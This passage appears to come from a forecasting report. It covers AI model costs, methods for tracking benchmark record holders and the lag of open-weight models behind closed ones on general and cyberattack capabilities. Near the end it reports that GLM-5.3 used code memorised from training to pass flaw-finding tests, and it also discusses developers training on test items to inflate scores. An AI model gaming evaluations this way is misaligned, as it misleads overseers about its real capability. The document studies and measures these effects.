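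The gap also closes on any fixed task once the richest actors are almost certain to succeed. If a person with $30 already succeeds 97% of the time, a further fall in price barely helps them but helps a person with $4 a great deal. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. A capability threshold works in a similar way, because once the richest actors have crossed it, later price falls change only when those with less money cross it.

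### Why the newest capabilities stay expensive

The cost of reaching the highest scores has not fallen in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose between 2024 and 2025, because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, cost thousands of dollars. Spending has kept growing since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026.

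The philosopher Toby Ord expects this burden to last. He argues that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results, improves the model mainly by teaching it to make use of longer outputs, which users then have to pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The two positions are compatible if new capabilities tend to be expensive at first and then become cheap. In that case, a developer could announce that it has passed a capability threshold well before most misusers can afford to reach it, even if they can use the model that day.

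Computers have also become more expensive for home users in 2026, because demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce. The setup that Epoch AI priced in 2025 may therefore cost more now. This delays the access effect for people who want to avoid a provider, but makes little difference to those willing to use one.

### When money is the limit and when it is skill

RAND's weakest tier of attacker, one person with up to $1,000, could pay for 11 long runs with Opus or 21 with GLM-5.2, but only one Firefox exploit at the price Epoch AI reports. This budget limits how many difficult tasks the person can try, but it does not prevent them from trying. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same $1,000 would buy five to ten such exploits a year later.

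Lack of skill used to be the greater obstacle for novices, but in some technical work it no longer is. Turning a security patch into an exploit once required scarce experts in reverse engineering, a bottleneck that Anthropic says has largely disappeared. Its Mythos Preview model built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without help. But SecurityWeek reports that turning exploits into a real campaign "still requires further work", such as choosing victims and getting the exploit to them. Models can help with that too, but a novice has to know what to ask for and be able to judge the answer.

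In biology, the price of AI is a small part of what limits a misuser, because the laboratory work would take money and skill even if tokens were free. Paying for more models also does little for people who can't judge the answers, such as many of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

An organised criminal group with $1 million could buy about a thousand exploits at Epoch AI's price. It is more likely to be limited by the number of competent people who can use them, or by access to a better model, than by money. A state can afford almost any plan that exists for a public model, so its crossing date depends on whether it can get models that are not on sale.

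There is little sign so far that cheap capability has led to widespread harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls could easily miss attacks on companies, and three months is a short time. But the result fits the view that many would-be attackers were not being held back by the price of a model.

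## Building a running-maximum series from many developers' benchmark scores

Once a forecaster knows which models an actor can access and afford, the next step is to combine those models' scores into a series that can be compared with a threshold. A running maximum does this by recording, for each date, the highest score that any model in the set has reached so far. The calculation is simple, but it takes more work to decide which models to include, what date and score to give each one, and how to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

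### The procedure

1. Fix the set of models and the access rule. A series for the general public covers models on open sale or free to download. A series for a developer's vetted partners adds the restricted models that those partners can use. If the rule changes partway through, the series may jump when no model has improved.
2. Give each model a date that fits the rule: the day its service opened to the actor, or the day its weights became available to download. An announcement often comes too early for outsiders and too late for the developer's own staff.
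3. Choose one score per model. This means choosing a version and a setting, such as how much the model may reason before it answers. The setting should be one the actor can use and pay for.
4. Put all the scores on one scale. A single benchmark is enough if every model took it. Otherwise the forecaster needs an index that combines several.
5. Go through the models in order of date and keep each one that beats every earlier model.

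If M is the set of models, t(m) is the date of model m and s(m) is its score, the running maximum at date d is

R(d) = max of s(m), over all m in M with t(m) ≤ d

Step 5 looks like this as pseudocode:

```
sort models by date; on the same date, highest score first
record = -infinity
series = empty list
for each model in models:
    if model.score > record:
        record = model.score
        add (model.date, model.name, record) to series
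```

The crossing date is the date of the first entry at or above the threshold. Under the sorting rule, a developer that releases two versions on one day cannot set two records that day.

### Joining benchmarks that few models share

Step 4 is difficult because most models have scores on only a few of the available benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. Its dataset had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. No single benchmark could replace the index over a long period, because old models score zero on the hard benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on the easy ones.

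The method adapts item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, as they would if all the tasks were about equally hard.

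A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, since all of them are unknown beforehand. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values.

An invented example with three models and two benchmarks shows how this links models that have no benchmark in common. Both slopes are set to 1 for simplicity.

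| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | Not tested | 73% | 3 |

With the easy benchmark's difficulty set at 0, P's score implies an ability of 1 and Q's an ability of 2. Q scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2, and R's 73% on it implies an ability of 3. P and R are now on one scale, and the curve predicts that P would have scored 27% on the hard benchmark. But the link between P and R depends entirely on Q. If Q's true score on the hard benchmark were 60%, R's estimated ability would fall to 2.6, even with R's own score unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models tested on three or fewer benchmarks. Where a model had results at several settings, they used the highest.

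The fit does not determine the scale. Predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. The paper therefore sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a scale that is easier to read, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

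A single ability score per model predicts much of its performance. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained about 81% of the variation on average. Ability also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set.

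The choice of benchmarks still shapes the index. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. The newest benchmarks also tend to look harder than they are, because nearly every model so far has scored close to zero on them, and the curve is almost flat there.

### The Cyber-ECI

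An index built for one field is closer to what a misuse forecaster needs. In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of the method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. The scores came from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, public leaderboards and a security company's private test. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

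Some of the tasks are faulty or impossible, so a perfect model could not score 100%. In CyberGym, where models try to trigger crashes in software, about 5% of the flaws are described too vaguely to identify, so Epoch AI treated 95% as full marks. On ExploitGym it used 65%, because Wang and colleagues estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code. Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 then count as 27% rather than 17%. The exact cap made little difference to the index as long as it was at least 50%. Caps matter more for high scores, because without one, a model that had solved every solvable task would still be fitted as if it were below the maximum.

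Epoch AI scored the early and April versions of Mythos Preview separately, since commentators had confused them. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Benchmark saturation had added to the confusion, because both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them. The gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

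The benchmarks also count success differently. Most give a model one attempt per task, but OpenAI's simulated-network benchmark counts a success if any of 16 attempts works, and Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) allows eight attempts. Allowing more attempts makes a benchmark look easier, but the fitted difficulty can account for this if every model gets the same number. When OpenAI changed the set-up of its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch AI kept the old and new results separate.

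The index could not use some results. For example, Mythos Preview completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in three of ten tries, and no other model had completed it. The index uses average progress, which the institute did not publish for Mythos Preview, so this result was excluded.

### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

A May 2026 table from Epoch AI gives general ECI scores for models from many developers. Applying the procedure to every row, with each version's release date and starting from GPT-4, gives 17 record holders:

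| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.96 | 338 |
| 15 Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 127.78 | 88 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.91 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.68 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.83 | 98 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 145.07 | 22 |
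| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.27 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 148.13 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.21 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.45 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.19 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.89 | 14 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.63 | 14 |
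| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.73 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.35 | 47 |

Several prominent models never held the record. Both o3-mini (141.63) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.03) scored lower than o1, which came out before them. Grok 4 (147.43) scored lower than o3-pro, which came out a month earlier. GPT-5.2 (153.72) beat Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day.

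GPT-5.5 Pro's lead ended on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to ProPakistani, a news site, Epoch AI ranked Fable 5 first of 198 models, with a score of 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. It was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecaster working in December 2026 would also have to score models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Astra.

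With Fable 5 added, the leading model changed 17 times between March 2023 and June 2026, and the leading developer changed 11 times. OpenAI still held the record for about 80% of that period, Google for 12% and Anthropic for 7%. A series that followed only OpenAI would have matched the record most of the time, but nobody could have known in 2023 to follow OpenAI.

The list of leading models depends on which date is used for each model. The table also gives publication dates, and o3's is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first announced it. Using publication dates, o1 would have led for 15 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. But outsiders could not use o3 until April 2025, and testers scored the April version, so the April date is the right one for tracking what most misusers could use.

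### How long leaders last

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The intervals in the table are consistent with this. After GPT-4, the median lead was 52 days, and no model after o1 led for more than about two months.

Because leads are short, an evaluator who takes two months to test a model and publish its score will often be describing one that another model has already overtaken. A series updated once a quarter can miss several leaders entirely, although the next score will bring it up to the level they reached. It may also date a crossing by the score's publication instead of the model's release, which the forecaster can fix by entering the release date afterwards.

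GPT-4's long lead may partly reflect missing data, because the table has no score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The April 2024 version scored 127.64, compared with 125.96 for GPT-4. If the November version was also better than GPT-4, GPT-4 led for less than eight months, though OpenAI would still have held the record.

### Errors in the series

The record rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a one-point error in a score can move a crossing date by about a month.

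#### Unequal testing

Models do better when testers give them better tools, more time to reason or more attempts. In an October 2025 table from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 137.97 without extended reasoning and 142.39 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. That gap equals about four months of progress. GPT-5 scored 150.00 at its medium setting and 148.45 at high, a drop more likely due to noise or a different mix of tests than to the extra reasoning. By May 2026, the table listed the same score for all settings of a model.

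Using the best setting for each model favours models tested at many settings, because each extra try is another chance of a lucky result. The remedy is to give every model the same tools and token limit, and to build a separate series for actors who can afford only a cheaper setting. Epoch AI uses consistent set-ups for the benchmarks it runs itself, but most of the benchmarks behind the index come from outside sources whose set-ups vary.

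#### Saturated benchmarks

Near the top of the S-shaped curve, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the same ability gap that produces a 23-point difference in percentage scores in the middle of the range produces only a 3-point difference near the top, between 95% and 98%. A few mislabelled questions can hide a gap that small. A forecaster should cap the maximum score on benchmarks with faulty tasks, as Epoch AI did, and add harder benchmarks before the leading models reach the top of the old ones.

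#### Training on test items

By training on a benchmark's questions or close imitations of them, a developer can raise a model's score without improving the underlying ability. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by fitting the index twice. One fit used benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published results, so developers had a reason to train for them. The other used benchmarks that no leading developer had reported.

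Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

An average across all models can also hide inflated scores for some of them. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. Every record holder in the table is closed, so this inflation would not have changed the overall record, but it could make a series for actors limited to open-weight models cross a threshold too early. Private tests and tests written after a model's release protect best against this.

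#### Missing models

Leaving out a model can only lower a running maximum or leave it unchanged, so gaps in the data can delay the crossing date but not bring it forward. The index omits models with too few public results, and the May table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview. That omission matters in a series for Anthropic's partners, but not in one for the public, who could not use the model.

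A forecaster can list the missing models beside the series and estimate how much each could have changed the maximum. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which has no score, six days before GPT-5. Unless it was better than GPT-5, it could have led for only six days. A missing model with no strong successor could have raised the maximum for months, and the forecaster can give it a range of plausible scores instead of leaving it out.

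#### Revised scores

Every time Epoch AI adds results and refits the index, past scores can change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into it. A later version of the record series, also from Epoch AI, differs from the May table in several places:

| Model | May 2026 table | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 153.06 |
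| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 156.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | No longer a record |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not yet released | 162.48 |

If the threshold were 160, no model would have crossed it on the May scores, but in the later version GPT-5.5 Pro crossed it on 23 April, before the May table came out. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the leading developer changed five times if Fable 5 is added to the May table, but three times in the later version.

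GPT-5 stays at 150 because it fixes the scale. The largest revision in the table is to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was a month old in May and probably had the fewest results. Older models' scores can also change. Between October 2025 and May 2026, o3's best score rose from 144.16 to 147.27, which took it from below the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to above it.

A forecaster should take the whole series from one version of the index and save a copy. Adding Fable 5's later score to the May table would show a gain of 3.1 points over GPT-5.5 Pro, but the two models differ by only 0.8 points in the version that scored both. Defining the threshold by a named model or by raw scores on particular tests also helps, because the same index score can represent a different level of capability in another version.

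#### Lucky scores

A running maximum never goes down, so a score that is too high by luck stays in the series until a higher score replaces it. Suppose five models all have a true score of 150, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five measured scores will be about 151.7 on average. A sixth model with a true score of 151 then has about a one-in-three chance of raising the maximum. This is the same optimizer's curse that inflates the measured performance of a pool. It makes the series cross thresholds too early and then seem to stall.

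If a new model has to beat the record by at least one point, the fragile records set by o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro drop out of the table. The number of changes of developer up to April 2026 falls from ten to eight, but the series is always less than one point below the original. A forecast of when the record will cross a threshold depends on the record's level, so even a lot of doubt about who holds it has little effect on the forecast.

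Resampling measures the uncertainty more fully. Epoch AI draws benchmark scores at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refits the index on each draw. A forecaster can build a running maximum from each refit and see how widely the crossing dates vary. They can also count how often one model beats another in the same refit, which matters for close contests such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, whose intervals both run from about 159 to 165. Resampling does not remove the upward bias, because the maximum in each refit still favors models with lucky scores. Choosing the leader on half of the benchmarks and scoring it on the other half would reduce this bias.

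### One series for each subtask

Even an error-free general index can miss the crossing that matters to someone who combines models, because it gives each model one score across all subjects before picking the best. In the Alder and Birch example, an index based on each model's average would have shown no progress in March, when the composite frontier rose from 65 to 80.

Real models have uneven strengths too. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini models tended to beat theirs on GeoBench, which uses images. No Anthropic model ranked first on the general index between September 2024 and June 2026, but a Claude model might still have been the best choice for an attacker who needed programming help.

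To avoid this problem, a forecaster can build one running maximum for each subtask j, where s(m,j) is model m's score on that subtask:

R_j(d) = max of s(m,j), over all m in M with t(m) ≤ d

Each subtask has its own series and pass mark, and the project becomes feasible on the date the last series reaches its mark. All the series must use the same access rule, since one actor has to be able to use every model. A raw score is enough for a subtask covered by only one benchmark, and where there are several, the forecaster can combine them with the ECI method, as Epoch AI did for cybersecurity.

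The main drawback of a series for one subtask is that it has less data. Only a fifth of the possible scores are available across 38 benchmarks, so such a series will often lack the newest model or rest on a single run. Lucky scores then distort the series more, which makes it more important to repeat runs that come close to a pass mark.

Some subtasks have no usable benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, a skill that may matter as much to a cyberattack as writing exploits. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, and *The Epoch Brief* put the June total at about 1,500.

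But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecaster can only give a wide range of crossing dates for a subtask like this. The Cyber-ECI is a poor substitute because it mostly measures exploit writing, and a jump in that skill could be mistaken for a jump in finding flaws.

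## DeepSeek-R1, Chinese open-weight releases and the lag behind closed models

Every model that has held the ECI record since GPT-4 is closed. Open-weight models reach the same scores later, so someone who wants a private copy has to wait. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated this lag at about a year. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that trailed OpenAI's best by a few months at most. Later estimates of the lag have ranged from about two to ten months.

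### What forecasters expected before R1

Epoch AI published its estimate of a one-year lag in November 2024. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed ones "but with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

There were already signs that AI leads did not last long. *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) covered a State of AI report that found rivals had eroded most of OpenAI's lead within a year. This suggested that OpenAI's methods were not staying secret, but it did not show how soon anyone could download a model of the same quality.

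### What was surprising about R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first reached R1's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different ages, 130 days before R1's release. Counting back gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December, 46 days before R1. The API version, whose score Epoch AI lists, followed on 17 December.

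R1 came close to the full o1 in capability. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the improved R1 of May 2025 has an ECI of 142.19, against 142.83 for o1, a difference well within the index's margin of error. Eleven days after R1's original release, Epoch AI described it as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

A forecaster who added the one-year lag to o1-preview's release date would have expected an open-weight match in September 2025, but R1 arrived eight months earlier. DeepSeek also surprised people by giving the weights away. Until then, people could use this level of reasoning only through OpenAI's service. R1's low price let many more people afford it.

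It was less surprising that DeepSeek could build such a model. On 26 December 2024, it had released V3, the base model for R1. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, V3 scores 132.34, above Llama 3.1 405B at 128.05. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama. Its estimate for the May 2025 version of R1 is 4.0 × 10²⁴, only 18% more. Turning a strong ordinary model into a reasoning model evidently took little extra computing power, so any developer with a model like V3 was close to having something like o1. A forecaster tracking V3 could have seen this, though perhaps not that R1 would follow within 25 days.

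R1 was also much weaker at hacking than at answering questions. In tests by CAISI, the original R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, which came out more than six months later. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, R1 scored 16.7% against GPT-5's 73.5%. A forecaster concerned with cyberattacks therefore had less reason to revise a crossing date than one concerned with general knowledge.

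### Matching a score to a date

To measure a lag, a forecaster needs scores for open and closed models from the same version of an index. For an open-weight model m, with score s(m) and weights available from date t(m),

lag(m) = t(m) − earliest t(c), over all closed models c with s(c) ≥ s(m)

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model has an ECI of 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. GPT-5 Pro had set a closed record of 150.21 on 7 October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.45 on 18 November. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the first closed model to reach K2.6's score, so K2.6 lagged closed models by 153 days, or about five months.

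The lag estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI's interval for K2.6's score runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to match K2.6 is GPT-5, and the lag is 256 days. At the top, K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model in the record series on its release date. Some of the error probably shifts all models' scores together, which does not affect the comparison, but the lag likely remains uncertain by several months.

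The same method gives these lags for six Chinese open-weight models, each with a higher score than the one before:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | ECI | First closed model to match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | o1 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | Alibaba | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.81 | o3 | 100 days |
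| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.46 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.94 | GPT-5 | 243 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by 0.09 points. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, o3-pro would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been 231 days instead of 173.

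The formula measures how old an open model's level of ability is on the day its weights come out. To predict when open models will reach a threshold, a forecaster needs to know how long an open model takes to match a given closed one. That wait is usually longer, because open-weight models improve in jumps. Raschka's method puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, about level with a closed model from May 2024. But Llama was also the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. By Raschka's measure, R1's lag of 130 days was longer than Llama's, so how surprising R1 looks depends partly on how the lag is measured.

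### Estimates since R1

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 3 months, or about 7 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of 4 months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. A Mozilla analysis, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also found a lag of about 4 months.

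Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so converting the point gap into months gives about twice Epoch AI's average lag. The three 2026 models in the table also trailed by more than Epoch AI's average, at 153 to 243 days. A forecaster should check how an average lag was calculated before adding it to a crossing date.

In December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open-weight model, about three months behind closed models. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date, so without Chinese releases the lag would have been almost twice as long.

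Doubleword's *Prediction* fitted a line to the shrinking gap on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's 93-day figure is for the same day. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, but it would not necessarily keep shrinking at the same rate.

Other long-run measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses an Artificial Analysis index, found that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was about 2 to 3.5 months for later leading releases. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares when open and closed models reached the same score levels on many benchmarks, found that the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. On private benchmarks, it puts the best open models 8 to 10 months behind. Together,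 these results don't support a forecast that the lag will keep falling.

Estimates of the lag on cybersecurity tasks are about half a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 on the Cyber-ECI. Counting back 6-7 months from October, as Epoch AI's newsletter does, gives March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is the model GLM-5.3 matched, the lag was under five months at the end of August, when Z.ai was due to release the weights.

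Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also show a large gain. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, although the two tests may have used different set-ups.

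### Two government tests of GLM-5.2

The most detailed public evidence on the cyber lag comes from AISI's July 2026 study. Its first part used 70 narrow tasks testing individual skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Of these, 18 were for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

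AISI tested models on 70 tasks that allowed comparison with older models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per task.

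The second part tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. AISI had each model attempt a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

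Across both parts, the lag was 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests, it had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the July result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026.

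AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks to test whether the gap between open-weight and closed models had held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which was released in June, and neither completed the hardest network. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

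CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI ran different benchmarks and combined them using item response theory, the method behind the ECI, so the agreement is good evidence for a four-month lag on short cyber tasks. But CAISI found a longer lag in overall ability, where GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

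The gap was widest on tests that developers could not have trained for. On CAISI's private PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, against 81.0% for GPT-5.5 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

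### Why the estimates differ

One model can have a lag of two months or seven, depending on the comparison:

| GLM-5.2 compared on | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.ai | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, from AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
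| Cyber benchmarks, from CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| 32-step network attack, from AISI | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The lag varies by ability because developers do not improve every ability at the same rate. Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on working out furniture assembly from photos, longer than its average for general ability.

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5 months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than a model released 7 months earlier. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, was 95 days behind in Raschka's general comparison. On the same attack, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading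 American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model to run a whole operation therefore has to wait longer for a capable one than someone who needs help with a single step.

The effort testers put in can change the result as much as the model does. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million. If testers give a closed model more tokens than an open one, they will overstate the lag. Instructions also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

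The lag can look too short when a model has seen the test material in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training helped it in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it need not distort every comparison, but it makes such tests a poor measure of a model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar code.

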